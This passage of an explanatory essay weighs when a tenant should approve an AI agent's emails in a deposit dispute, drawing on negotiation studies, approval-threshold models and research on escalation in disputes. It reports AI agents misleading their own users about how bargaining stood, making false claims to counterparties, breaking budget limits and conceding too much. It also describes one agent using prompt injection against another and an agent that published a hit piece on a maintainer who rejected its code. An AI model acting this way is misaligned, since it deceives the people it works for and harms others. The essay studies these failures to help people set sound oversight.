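Tests of newer models are less favourable to letting the agent negotiate without its user. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models, most of them released in 2026, across seven games that included selling a car, agreeing on an hourly rate and dividing camping supplies. In one condition, the agent had a written description of what its user wanted and negotiated alone. In the other, it could talk to its user before and during the bargaining,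 and needed the user's consent to the final deal. A second language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the user.

Agents with an active user earned 13.7 percent more on average. They opened with more ambitious offers in some games, conceded in smaller steps and made 5.0 offers per negotiation instead of 2.9, so negotiations took longer. The gain ranged from 35.8 percent in a simple price negotiation to 1.4 percent in the car sale, with no clear effect in two games about dividing several kinds of goods. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average gain was only 1.7 percent, which could be due to chance.

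Two further conditions show where the financial gain came from. Users who talked to the agent properly at the start and then answered everything with a phrase such as "I'll leave it to you" gained 7.0 percent, about half of the full benefit. Users who answered that way from the beginning gained nothing. Supporters of delegation can cite the first result to argue for a thorough briefing, which captures about half the gain with no later interruptions. But full delegation gives up the other half, which came from users staying involved.

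Involvement also had drawbacks. In 14.3 percent of negotiations with an active user, the agent misled its own user at least once, usually by misreporting how the bargaining stood. One falsely told its user that the seller had refused to lower the price. The rate was 50 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Misconduct towards the other side, such as false claims about earlier offers, rose from 2.6 to 5.5 percent. Much of this also happened with the passive user, who didn't get the extra money. A tenant who keeps the approval step but taps "yes" every time would be in a similar position.

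The simulated users could not see what the agents wrote to each other, so they had to rely on their own agent's account, whereas a tenant can open the landlord's email and check. The simulated users also never got tired or lost their tempers, and they knew exactly what each outcome was worth to them. Pan and colleagues therefore show what a user adds when clear-headed and attentive, but the argument for leaving the user out is mainly about users who are neither.

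### Broken budgets and premature deals

If nobody reads the messages, the agent's errors reach the counterparty. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) was an early catalogue of costly ones. It had nine models, all now old, bargain with one another over real products such as phones, cars and houses. The buyer's agent had a budget it must not exceed, and the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost and must not sell below it. Both limits existed only as text in the agents' instructions.

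| Model | Buyer exceeded the budget | Seller went below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

The researchers set some budgets too low for any acceptable deal, to see whether the agents would walk away. Buyer agents exceeded their budgets only when the budget was below the retail price. The best bargainer overall, o3, did so more often than GPT-4o-mini, which closed few deals, so bargaining well did not guarantee staying within budget.

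Generous budgets caused other errors. Some buyers told the seller their budget early on, despite an instruction not to, and then paid more than the list price because the seller raised the price to match. Buyers with large budgets also tended to accept the first price within budget, and their discounts were up to nine percentage points smaller than those of buyers with tight budgets. A tenant who writes "take nothing under $900" in the mandate could run into the same problem if the agent treats $900 as the target and accepts the first offer above it. Other agents made the opposite mistake and kept haggling after the seller had named a final price, until the experiment stopped them at 30 rounds.

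Tests from 2026 suggest that better models still have these faults. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, a July study of selling to several possible buyers, reports that leading models sold below their cost limit in as many as 38.3 percent of negotiations. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained for the task never did. Before the training, it did so 7.5 percent of the time and captured far less of the available profit. Training can therefore fix this fault, but people who connect a general-purpose assistant to their mailbox do not get the specially trained model.

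*TERMS-Bench* (2026), a May test of 13 models, also separates bargaining skill from reliability. GLM-5.1 got the best terms when it made a deal but also committed critical violations of the rules. The models were also poor at reading the other side. They earned less when the counterparty's messages contained useful clues, and their estimates of the counterparty did not improve over ten rounds. This makes it less likely that an agent left alone for six weeks will come to understand the landlord. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), an August study of supply contracts, is more encouraging. It finds that more capable models create more value and more reliably avoid contracts that leave their own side worse off than no deal.

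A supporter of delegation can accept even the high error rates if each error costs little. By the earlier estimate, approving every message takes about $53 of the tenant's time. If an agent broke its limit in 38.3 percent of disputes, each breach would have to cost the tenant about $138 before approval was worth it. A hard limit in the software that blocks any offer below $900 would also help. But this calculation holds only for errors whose cost can be estimated, and an admission or a threat can put the whole $1,200 at risk without breaking any numerical limit.

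### Bargains between people who get along

In all of these experiments, people or programs met to make a deal. The employees in Project Deal were colleagues who would see one another at work the next day, and half of the things they traded cost $12 or less. The chip traders played for small bonuses and could not write freely to one another. If a deal fell through, both sides were back where they started, whereas the landlord and tenant already disagree about what happened to the carpet, and one of them has the other's money.

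An agent can do well in the first kind of setting and badly with a person who is trying to exploit it. Wall Street Journal journalists talked an agent that ran a small shop into giving away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). The journalists were playing and had no deposit to protect. Agents can also attack one another. 凤凰网 reports that Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, some over leases. In one, an agent used a prompt injection to try to extract the other side's private information.

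The games also leave out much of what makes the six consequential messages risky. A player can lose chips by offering too many, but can't admit to damage or threaten a lawsuit, and no judge will read the transcript. The negotiations last minutes or a few dozen turns, so they don't test how an agent behaves after weeks of hostile replies. In most of them the other party is also an AI agent, while the landlord is likely to be a person who can take offence.

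According to 凤凰网, Anthropic is still weighing how often its own negotiating agents should consult the user and how suspicious they should be of the other side. It has also explored having the user supply a signed document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Such a document would define the tenant's mandate more clearly, but the agent would still have to recognise when an unexpected email from the landlord falls outside it.

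## The case for asking about only some messages

An approval request takes the tenant's time, and it helps only if the message is bad and the tenant notices. Supporters of selective approval would therefore let the agent send the 34 routine emails alone and have it ask about the six consequential ones. They agree that the tenant can't take back a sent email, but they think mistakes do more harm in some emails than in others.

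### An email agent with two thresholds

The idea is older than language models. In a 1994 article, "Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload", Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory described software that learned to handle its user's mail. The email agent learned to prioritise, delete, forward, sort and archive messages, according to *Agents*, a set of Brandeis University course notes on the article. Maes and Kozierok had already explained how the agent chose between acting and asking in *Learning Interface Agents* (1993).

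The agent recorded what its user did with each message, along with features of the message such as the sender and the words in the subject line. When a new message arrived, the agent found the most similar past messages, for example the closest five, and predicted an action from what the user had done with them. It also computed a confidence level, which was high when those messages were very similar to the new one and the user had handled them the same way. If confidence passed a "tell-me" threshold, the agent suggested the action. If it passed a higher "do-it" threshold, the agent acted without asking and kept a record for the user to read later.

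The user set both thresholds separately for each kind of action, and could require more confidence for actions that were harder to reverse. For example, a user might let the agent file a message at a confidence of 0.6 but delete one only at 0.95.

This works only if the agent has low confidence when it is wrong, because it will act on a confident mistake without asking the person. In early tests, seven calendar agents built on the same design worked through several months' worth of meeting problems and ended up with high confidence in most of their correct predictions and low confidence in almost all of their wrong ones. But the users were simulated, and Maes and Kozierok had not yet tested the email agent on real people.

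The design also depended on repetition, because the agent learned its user's habits. The tenant sends reminders repeatedly but accepts a settlement only once. Maes's agent would have found no similar case, so it would have had low confidence and left the decision to the tenant. A language model lacks this safeguard, because it can write a fluent acceptance without any past example from the tenant.

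Low confidence caused a different problem in the original design. Fleming and Cohen (1998), in *Interactive Interface Agents as Recommender Systems*, describe a user who files all mail from David Fleming in one folder and all mail about the hockey pool in another. When David Fleming writes about the hockey pool, the two folders score almost the same (2.272 and 2.201), so the agent probably does nothing and the user has to notice the unfiled message. Fleming and Cohen wanted the agent to ask in such cases if the question was worth more than a "bother threshold" set by the user. Less pressing questions would go into a "question box" for the user to open when convenient. After an answer, the agent would propose a general rule for the user to accept, edit or reject. In the deposit case, a tenant who approves sending the lease once could accept a rule that the landlord may always have a copy,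 and the agent would not ask about it again.

### Weighing a mistake against an interruption

Maes's users had to choose their thresholds by feel. Eric Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, showed how to calculate them from the benefits and drawbacks of each option. Horvitz worked at Microsoft on LookOut, a program that read each email its user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment without asking.

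Suppose the probability that the user wants an action is q. The expected value of acting is then

q × (value of a wanted action) + (1 − q) × (value of an unwanted action).

The expected value of doing nothing has the same form. Acting is better once q passes the point where the two are equal, which is

harm of an unwanted action ÷ (harm of an unwanted action + benefit of a wanted one).

If an unwanted action does nine times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the program should act only when it is more than 90 percent sure the person wants the action.

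Asking the user is a third option, usually better than doing something they didn't want but worse than doing what they did want, because it interrupts them. There are therefore two thresholds of certainty, as in Maes's agent, and the program should ask when its certainty falls between them. The thresholds depend on the circumstances. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should then be more certain before it acts. LookOut let users enter their own values for the outcomes or set the two thresholds directly.

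Horvitz also recommended "doing less" when the program is unsure, as long as it does the smaller thing correctly. If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week. Similarly, if the landlord names a figure at two in the morning, an email agent could reply that the tenant will answer by Friday and hold the counteroffer until the tenant wakes up.

LookOut's mistakes did little harm, since the user could close an unwanted calendar window. An unwanted email that can't be recalled does much more harm, so by the same reasoning an agent needs to be more certain before it sends email without asking.

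### When a review is worth its cost

For the tenant's decision, four quantities matter:

- p is the chance that a message is bad
- L is the loss if a bad message goes out
- c is the tenant's catch rate
- r is the cost of one review

If the agent sends a message without review, the expected loss is p × L. If the tenant reviews it, a bad message still gets through with probability 1 − c, so the expected loss falls to (1 − c) × p × L, but the tenant also pays r. Review is the cheaper choice when

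r + (1 − c) × p × L < p × L,

which simplifies to

c × p × L > r.

This resembles Horvitz's threshold between asking and acting, but adds a catch rate because people sometimes approve mistakes. It assumes that the tenant never makes a good draft worse.

Suppose that in the deposit case each message has a 2 percent chance of being bad, a review costs $2, and the tenant catches 70 percent of bad messages. A bad routine message, such as one with the wrong photographs attached, costs $30. A bad consequential message costs $2,000, which is more than the deposit because a careless admission could also lead to a claim for the carpet.

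Reviewing a routine message saves 0.7 × 0.02 × $30, or 42 cents, and costs $2. Reviewing a consequential one saves 0.7 × 0.02 × $2,000, or $28, for the same $2. The tenant should therefore review the six consequential messages and let the agent send the 34 routine ones without approval.

Without review, the expected loss is 34 × 0.02 × $30 = $20.40 from the routine messages and 6 × 0.02 × $2,000 = $240 from the consequential ones. If the tenant catches 70 percent of the errors in the messages they read, 30 percent of the expected loss from those messages remains.

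| What the tenant reviews | Cost of reviews | Routine losses | Consequential losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $20.40 | $240 | about $260 |
| All 40 messages | $80 | $6.12 | $72 | about $158 |
| Only the six | $12 | $20.40 | $72 | about $104 |
| All 40, but catching only 30% | $80 | $14.28 | $168 | about $262 |

With approval fatigue, shown in the last row, reviewing everything costs slightly more than reviewing nothing, because the tenant pays for all 40 reviews and still misses most of the mistakes. How far attention really falls has to be measured in experiments. The comparison also favors selective approval by assuming that a tenant who sees only six requests stays alert. But if the catch rate were 30 percent for those six as well, reviewing only them would cost about $200, still less than either alternative.

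### How far the numbers can move

If the loss really is $2,000, reviewing the six messages is worthwhile even when the agent rarely makes mistakes or the tenant misses most of them. If the tenant catches 70 percent of bad messages, review is worthwhile unless the agent gets fewer than one in 700 such messages wrong. If the agent gets 2 percent wrong, review is worthwhile unless the tenant catches fewer than one bad message in 20.

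Accounting for delay doesn't change which option costs less either. In the earlier bargaining example, waiting for approval cost the tenant $25 of the settlement. Even with that full amount added, selective approval costs about $129, still well below the $260 for no review.

The size of the loss matters more. With the other values fixed, review is worthwhile only when a bad message would cost more than about $143. If the worst the agent can do in week 5 is give away $100, the tenant should let it send the concession without review, even though the concession counts as consequential. The admission and the threat are different because they can put the whole deposit at risk. A tenant who applies the rule strictly would therefore sort messages by how much they could cost, which won't always give the same result as sorting them by type.

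The cost of a review also varies. At $25 an hour, and using the earlier time estimates, a routine approval costs about $1 and a consequential one about $3. If the tenant is already checking an offer, reading a waiting routine draft takes perhaps another half a minute. That time costs about 21 cents, less than the 42 cents the review saves. So the tenant should read waiting routine drafts while already at the screen, but the agent shouldn't interrupt the tenant for one. Fleming and Cohen's question box fits this pattern, as long as the routine messages can wait.

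Averages also hide how rarely review finds a mistake. With a 2 percent error rate, all six consequential messages are fine in about 89 percent of disputes. Most tenants who follow the rule would see six good drafts and might think the reviews wasted their time, even though catching the rare $2,000 mistake justifies them.

The rule can also account for delegation regret by counting what the tenant would pay to avoid having a message go out unseen as a benefit of review. For a routine message such as a reminder, review costs $1.58 more than it saves, so approving every message is the right choice for a tenant who would pay more than $1.58 each time.

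### What people say they want

Surveys give some support to asking about only some messages. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI. The survey covered 45 everyday tasks in nine areas of life, such as travel, health and communication. Each person rated one randomly chosen task from each area, for a total of 2,601 ratings. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it.

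| Answer | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| None | 16.0% |
| A little | 17.7% |
| A moderate amount | 25.6% |
| A lot | 25.8% |
| The entire amount | 15.0% |

About 69 percent of the answers fall between the two extremes. People also trusted a human-AI team (3.43 out of 5) more than an AI agent alone (3.02) and about as much as a human worker (3.41).

Communication was one of the areas people were most willing to hand over. Its average was 2.37 on a scale from 0 to 4, just behind travel at 2.40, and in 25.3 percent of its ratings people wanted the AI to do the entire task, the highest share in any area. The choice of tasks may explain why this seems to conflict with the Virginia Tech study, where students wanted more control over an email than over anything else. The communication tasks were drafting messages, translating, summarising conversations, scheduling appointments and dealing with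 customer service. Several of these involve no sending, and none was a dispute with a landlord. People may be happy to let an AI write their messages and still want to decide what gets sent.

Wheeler and colleagues also asked everyone who wanted at least a little automation how the AI should do the task. Of 2,156 usable answers, 66.2 percent described help or collaboration and 48.0 percent described the AI doing the work itself, including 25.6 percent that described both. One person wanted the AI to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Another wanted it to act alone but would "approve and review major changes". Selective approval would give the tenant something close to what these two people wanted.

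However, only 8.8 percent of the answers explicitly kept review, approval or a final say for the user. The researchers interpreted the answers as a preference for "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and people keep authority over important decisions. The 8.8 percent figure is weak evidence that people want to keep that authority. It probably understates the wish for approval, since the researchers didn't ask about approval directly and people often leave out what they take for granted. But it doesn't show that most people want to approve important messages, let alone that they agree on which messages are important.

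The sample was also unusual in that about 88 percent of participants called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about AI. They judged short descriptions of tasks, not agents that had just written to somebody in their name. Participants who trusted the AI more tended to want more automation, so a bad experience could well change their answers.

### Who decides which messages matter

The $104 figure is right only if something sorts the 40 messages perfectly before they go out. The tenant can't sort them by reading them all, since the rule is meant to save that work. A list of rules, the agent or a second model has to do the sorting, and each will make mistakes.

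Stopping a routine message unnecessarily wastes $1.58, while letting a consequential message through as routine adds $26 to the expected cost ($28 of lost protection less the $2 saved on the review). The software should therefore ask whenever a message has more than about a 6 percent chance of being consequential. A gate that stops all six consequential messages and ten routine ones would bring the total to about $120. A gate that misses two of the six would bring it to about $156, roughly the same as reviewing everything, and missing three is clearly worse.

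Supporters can accept a fairly crude method of choosing which messages need approval, as long as it errs towards asking. A tenant could start with a rule that holds any message containing a sum of money, a deadline, the word "court" or a description of the flat's condition. The rule would hold some harmless reminders, but it wouldn't depend on the agent's judgement.

The objection is harder to answer if the agent sorts its own messages. An agent that fails to detect that a message admits to damage will probably label it routine for the same reason, so the messages that skip review will be worse than average. Suppose one of the six skips review this way and has a 20 percent chance of being bad. Selective approval would then cost about $490, and reviewing everything about $266. This is a strong reason to keep the sorting separate from the model that writes the email, though a second model may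 miss some of the same problems.

### Harmless messages that matter later

Even a perfect sorter would have to judge a message before anyone knows its consequences. Suppose the landlord writes, "I'll send the 800 on Friday, then", and the agent answers, "Thanks, Friday works." The reply reads like an acknowledgement, but the landlord could treat it as acceptance of $800. It contains no figure or legal term, so the tenant's list of words would not stop it.

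Supporters can reply that L should already include such cases. If a small share of bad routine messages cost $2,000 instead of $30, the average loss rises, and the tenant should review every routine message once that share passes about 6 percent. At 1 percent, the average loss is about $50, and under the rule the tenant should still let the agent send routine messages unseen. Nobody has good figures for this share in real disputes, so the reply identifies what the tenant would need to know but doesn't settle whether to review routine messages.

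Another approach is to ask whether a later message could repair the mistake. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) proposes a standard called "justified delegation". An agent should get more freedom only where there is evidence that its authority has firm limits, that somebody will detect its failures, that recovery is safe, and that human control fits the task. The tenant can send a missing attachment the next day but can't make the landlord forget an admission. Under this standard, the agent could resend documents without approval but would need approval to add its own remarks. That rule would also have caught the friendly line about the carpet in the move-out photographs email.

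Zhu and Cai present their standard as a heuristic and give no way to score it. They also warn that a takeover button does not prove effective control. The same caution applies to an approval button that the tenant presses without reading the message.

### If the agent gets worse as the dispute goes on

The calculation gives every message the same 2 percent chance of being bad, but a reply to an angry landlord in week 5 may be riskier than a first polite request. Agents may or may not drift in long disputes, but if they do, there is more reason to review both the six messages and the rest. With the other values unchanged, reviewing routine messages becomes worthwhile once about one in ten is bad.

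The tenant would have to notice the change, which is hard for someone who doesn't read the routine messages. Maes's agent kept a report of everything it had done alone, and the tenant could use the sent folder in the same way. But one dispute provides little evidence. If the tenant reads ten sent messages and the error rate has risen to 10 percent, they have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one bad message. If the rate is still 2 percent, the chance is 18 percent. Finding a bad message is therefore a reason to look more closely, but finding none is only mildly reassuring.

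A safer version of the rule can take effect before any errors show up. The tenant can decide in week 1 that the agent must ask about every message after the landlord first makes an accusation, mentions a lawyer or refuses to pay. This would catch a dispute that turns hostile in one email, but it would help less if the agent's tone hardens a little each week while the landlord stays polite.

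## Whether tone and demands drift in a long dispute, and why

A tenant who lets the agent send routine emails without approval is relying on it to write in week 5 much as it did in week 1. But the agent's tone might gradually harden until a reminder reads like an accusation, or its demands might soften until the tenant has lost several hundred dollars, even though no single email was obviously bad.

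Researchers have tested language models in many disputes, mostly using models from 2024 and 2025 in exchanges that lasted minutes. Some of those models escalated readily, and others conceded too easily. It is much less certain that either tendency grows over weeks, and the measurements so far conflict.

### Counting escalations

Judging whether an agent escalates requires a way to count escalation. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) uses a scheme from the 1980s that sorts what people say in a conflict into appeals to interests, rights and power. Proposals, concessions, statements of need and hopeful remarks count as cooperative. Threats, accusations and appeals to rules or fairness count as competitive. Facts and remarks about procedure are neutral, and thanks and apologies go in a leftover class. The cooperative, neutral and leftover classes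 together count as non-competitive.

The researchers, most of them at the University of Southern California, then work out three figures for each speaker:

escalation ratio = non-competitive messages answered competitively ÷ all non-competitive messages received

de-escalation ratio = competitive messages answered non-competitively ÷ all competitive messages received

reciprocity = messages of one kind answered in kind ÷ all messages of that kind received

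Suppose the deposit dispute includes these eight emails from the landlord, each with a reply from the agent.

| Email | What the landlord does | What the agent does in reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says the inspection report is in the post (neutral) | Thanks the landlord (leftover class) |
| 2 | Asks for another week to find the cleaning receipt (neutral) | Threatens to go to court (competitive) |
| 3 | Says the lease allows deductions for stains (competitive) | Cites the law on deposits (competitive) |
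| 4 | Offers $700 (cooperative) | Asks for $1,100 (cooperative) |
| 5 | Accuses the tenant of lying (competitive) | Sends the move-out photographs (neutral) |
| 6 | Explains that the carpet was new in spring (neutral) | Calls the deduction unfair (competitive) |
| 7 | Raises the offer to $800 (cooperative) | Comes down to $1,000 (cooperative) |
| 8 | Asks for the tenant's new address (neutral) | Gives the address (neutral) |

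Six of the landlord's emails are non-competitive, and the agent answers two of them (2 and 6) competitively, so its escalation ratio is 2/6, or 33 percent. It answers one of the two competitive emails calmly, so its de-escalation ratio is 50 percent. It answers the other competitively, so its competitive reciprocity is the remaining 50 percent.

This agent escalates after one of the three non-competitive emails in the first half of the thread and one of the three in the second half, so its rate of escalation doesn't drift. Detecting drift requires comparing early messages with late ones, because a single figure for the whole thread would not show a change.

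The ratio also counts some moves that the tenant may want. The scheme labels citing deposit law as competitive, however politely the agent does it, and many tenants would be annoyed with an agent that never mentioned the law. Some labels are also wrong. Kwon and colleagues' annotators agreed too seldom when they labelled messages from scratch, so GPT-4o did the labelling and people checked a sample. Its labels were right 81 percent of the time. In the thread above, one wrong label on a reply would move the escalation ratio from 33 percent to 17 or 50 percent. Such errors can average out over hundreds of disputes, but a tenant can learn little from the ratio for a single dispute.

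Demands are easier to track than tone because they are stated in numbers. In the original deposit case, the agent comes down from $1,200 to $950 while the landlord goes up from $800 to $950, so the agent gives up $250 and the landlord $150. This is drift if the tenant did not want those concessions.

### Buyers and sellers of a basketball jersey

Kwon and colleagues applied the formulas to 248 role-played disputes between people from a collection called KODIS. One person plays a buyer who paid $75 for a Kobe Bryant jersey for a sick nephew but received something else. The other plays a seller who insists the listing never mentioned Bryant. Each has already posted a nasty review of the other, and they argue over a refund, the reviews and who should apologise.

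The researchers then had language models play both parts. They ran 500 disputes between two copies of GPT-4o mini, 250 between copies of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 250 between copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash. They gave each copy adjectives describing its personality and a set of weights for how much each issue mattered to it. They matched the spread of personalities to that of the human players.

GPT-4o mini escalated more readily and reacted strongly to competitive moves, while Claude seldom escalated and mostly answered them calmly. People did some of each, depending on the situation. A tenant in 2025 could therefore have got a combative or a calm agent from the same instructions by choosing a different company's model.

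Both the models and people also escalated more when they played the seller than when they played the buyer. Based on Kwon and colleagues' regression coefficients, the gap in escalation ratio was about 22 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, 14 for Claude, 7 for Gemini and 17 for people. The seller is the accused party and has the money, like the landlord in the deposit case. If the pattern carries over, an agent is more likely to escalate when it writes for a landlord than when it writes for a tenant.

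The study is somewhat reassuring about drift. As a dispute went on, people moved from facts towards needs, proposals and concessions. The models' mix of moves changed less, with Claude closest to the human pattern. GPT-4o mini appealed to rights at a steadily high rate. It was combative from the start, a fault that a tenant could notice in the first few emails. But the simulated disputes lasted at most 25 rounds and had no gaps of several days between messages, so they can't rule out a slower change.

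An earlier study with the same scenario, *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025), measured tone instead of moves. It ran 250 disputes with each of four models and used a classifier to rate the anger in every message. All four models sounded angrier than people. Claude Sonnet 3.7, the conciliatory model in the later study, had the highest average anger score, about 0.65 against 0.29 for people. Yet it almost never walked away from a dispute, while Gemini 2.0 Flash walked away from 53 percent.

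A model can sound furious while making conciliatory moves. Part of this mismatch may come from the classifier, which could mistake forceful wording for anger, but measures of tone and of negotiating moves still detect different problems. A tone check would miss a polite threat to sue, which a rule against threats would stop, though that rule would let through an angrily worded offer.

### ChatGPT in five parking disputes

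*Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* (Tantucci and Culpeper, 2026), a study from Lancaster University, found a change over time. The researchers took five real arguments over parking that had been filmed and posted on YouTube. At each turn, they gave ChatGPT 4.0 everything said so far and asked for the "most plausible response" by the next speaker. They gave each reply two points for every stock insult or threat, one for every rude or negative word and one for aiming it at "you", plus an adjustment for length, so a bare "Idiot!" gets three points before the adjustment.

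People were ruder than ChatGPT overall, mainly because they swore more. ChatGPT insulted by implication more often, in 27 percent of its turns compared with 9 percent of human turns. When a driver asked what the matter had to do with the other man, the real man swore at him, while ChatGPT wrote the reply as "I'm just pointing it out—it's called being considerate". Later in the argument, the real passenger said "Excuse me" and asked the man to move, while the passenger in ChatGPT's version told him to get a grip.

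ChatGPT's rudeness also rose by about 0.08 points per turn. The interval printed beside that estimate, 0.1 to 0.14, doesn't contain it, presumably because of a misprint. In the argument with the passenger, ChatGPT had one man threaten to scratch the other's car with a key. Tantucci and Culpeper conclude that a hostile conversation can gradually override a model's training to be polite, and that there is no clear solution as long as companies build models to imitate people.

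That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. ChatGPT was playing a party to a quarrel, and a furious driver would most plausibly say something furious, so a rude reply was a correct answer. A tenant's agent has to get the deposit back for somebody who must live with the result. To test whether hostility spreads into that job, researchers would have to give the model the same arguments and ask it to reply on a user's behalf.

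ChatGPT's own replies also never entered the conversation. At each turn it received what the real people had said, and those people were getting angrier. The rise therefore shows that the model matched their tone, but it doesn't show that the model's own earlier replies would make its later ones angrier if the other side stayed polite.

Companies have since replaced all the models in these studies. Pan and colleagues' 11,200 negotiations used models from 2026, but those agents were selling cars and dividing camping supplies, and nobody had accused them of lying. The tenant can use the results for older models to learn what to watch for, but not to estimate how often a current agent will do it.

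### How the landlord reads the tone

An agent that insults by implication is a particular problem in email, because readers are bad at detecting tone in it. In *Egocentrism over E-Mail* (2005), the psychologists Justin Kruger, Nicholas Epley and colleagues had people send each other serious and sarcastic statements. The senders expected readers to tell which was which nearly 80 percent of the time. Email readers were right 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, while people who listened to a recording were right almost 75 percent of the time.

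People can misjudge tone in either direction. If the agent writes "As I'm sure you remember, the lease says 14 days", the tenant may read it as a friendly reminder and the landlord as a sneer. Tantucci and Culpeper cite a small earlier study by Culpeper in which people judged unconventional insults more impolite than stock ones, other things being equal. A tenant who skims drafts for swear words would miss the unconventional rudeness that ChatGPT favoured.

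Software also has trouble with tone. *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (Rakshit, Hale and colleagues, 2025) compared two programs on the jersey disputes. The older one labelled the sentence "I have proof, and you're not willing to look at it" as joy, while GPT-4o labelled it as anger. GPT-4o's anger scores also correlated much more strongly with the frustration that participants reported (0.54, compared with 0.29 for the older program), but they still account for less than a third of the variation in that frustration.

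Tone seems to matter a good deal to the outcome. Rakshit and colleagues studied 2,025 of the human disputes and found that 19 percent ended without agreement. The rate was 33 percent in the quarter with the most reported frustration and 6 percent in the quarter with the least. In a similar collection of friendly bargaining over camping supplies, only 3 percent failed.

Buyers started out angrier than sellers whether or not the two sides later agreed. When sellers responded with anger, both sides got angrier and the talks tended to collapse, but when sellers stayed calm, the buyers' anger faded. Sellers in the disputes that ended well also showed more compassion at the outset, and buyers returned it. The researchers didn't assign anyone to be calm, so some of the failed disputes may have involved people who were harder to satisfy. Still, the pattern agrees with older research on conflict,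 which found that anger can win concessions from someone who wants to make a sale but provokes retaliation in a dispute.

This makes a calm agent valuable even to a tenant who is entirely in the right. The agent can write a sympathetic sentence without effort, but it has to choose the sentence carefully, because a judge could read "I understand the carpet was expensive to replace" as an admission.

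### Agents that give too much away

A drift towards the landlord's position is harder to notice than rudeness, because a generous email doesn't look alarming. In the jersey disputes, the models started making concessions earlier than people did and kept making them for longer. Kwon and colleagues call these concessions premature, but their prompt partly caused them by telling each model to offer at least one compromise or concession whenever it rejected an offer. An agent without that instruction might have held out for longer.

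Their results on personality are more useful. Each one-unit rise in assigned agreeableness went with a score, out of 100, that was 4.4 points lower for GPT-4o mini, 4.5 for Gemini and 2.5 for Claude. Among people, agreeableness had no significant effect on the score. Claude also scored about 3 points higher for each one-unit rise in its opponent's agreeableness.

A tenant who asks the agent to be "warm and flexible" may therefore end up with less money. Two things weaken that inference. The researchers had given more agreeable agents a stronger interest in an apology, so the agents were not all pursuing the same goals. And in Anthropic's office market, where real goods changed hands, the bargaining style people asked for had almost no effect on prices.

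An agent's demands can change a lot during a dispute. In one simulation, a buyer played by Claude first asked the seller to remove a bad review and apologise. Several messages later it offered to settle "without asking for a refund", and it ended with an apology and no bad reviews, but none of its $75. This may have been a good result, because the buyer had said that the apology mattered most. The same trade would be a very bad result for a tenant who wants $1,200 and doesn't care about an apology.

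Yang and Nyarko (2026), summarizing earlier research in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, also report that models tend to concede when a human bargainer would hold out, and that people can exploit them just by persisting. Tests by Pan and colleagues suggest that newer models still do this, since agents that negotiated alone conceded in larger steps than agents with an active user.

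In a long dispute, a landlord can easily keep repeating the same offer. Suppose the agent opens at $1,200, the landlord repeats "$800 and no more" every few days, and after each refusal the agent gives up 10 percent of the remaining gap. The first concession is $40 and each later one is smaller. After ten refusals the agent is asking for about $940, having given up $260 while the landlord has conceded nothing. The agent would still be above a $900 floor set in its mandate, and no single email would have looked wrong to a tenant checking drafts one at a time. A limit on how much the agent may concede without getting anything in return would have stopped it early.

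### An insurance claim and a rejected piece of code

Two incidents with OpenClaw agents show escalation outside the laboratory. In one, according to Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an agent "escalated a dispute with an insurance company" and the insurer reopened an investigation. Li gives the incident only one sentence, based on a company's blog, and doesn't quote the agent's emails or say what its user had asked for.

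The incident may have ended well for the user, if the insurer reconsidered a claim it had been about to refuse. Firmness sometimes works, and an agent that never pushes would represent its user poorly. But people are more likely to tell the story of a dispute they won than of one that got their claim closed for good. One anecdote can't show whether escalation helps on average. It also can't show whether this agent became harsher over several emails or just sent one harsh email.

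The second incident is much better documented. In February 2026 an agent under the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library for the programming language Python. Willison describes the change as a response to a request for a minor speed improvement that the project had labelled a good first task. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about him. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer*, the post accused Shambaugh of discrimination and hypocrisy, and the agent later apologised.

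In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, Shambaugh uses the agent's public activity log to show that it worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the 1,100-word attack 8 hours in. The pace suggests that no person was typing.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and The Shamblog's follow-up to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* prints the operator's statement. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent posted it. When the agent reported a comment from another programmer, the operator usually told it to reply without checking first, with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator advised it to "act more professional" only after the attack had drawn complaints.

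The agent also had a personality file with instructions including "Don't stand down" and not to let people or other AIs bully it, but also not to be an asshole. The file included an invitation for the agent to revise it over time, and the operator could not say when the line about standing down had appeared. Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed it, and a 5 percent chance that a person wrote the post while posing as an agent.

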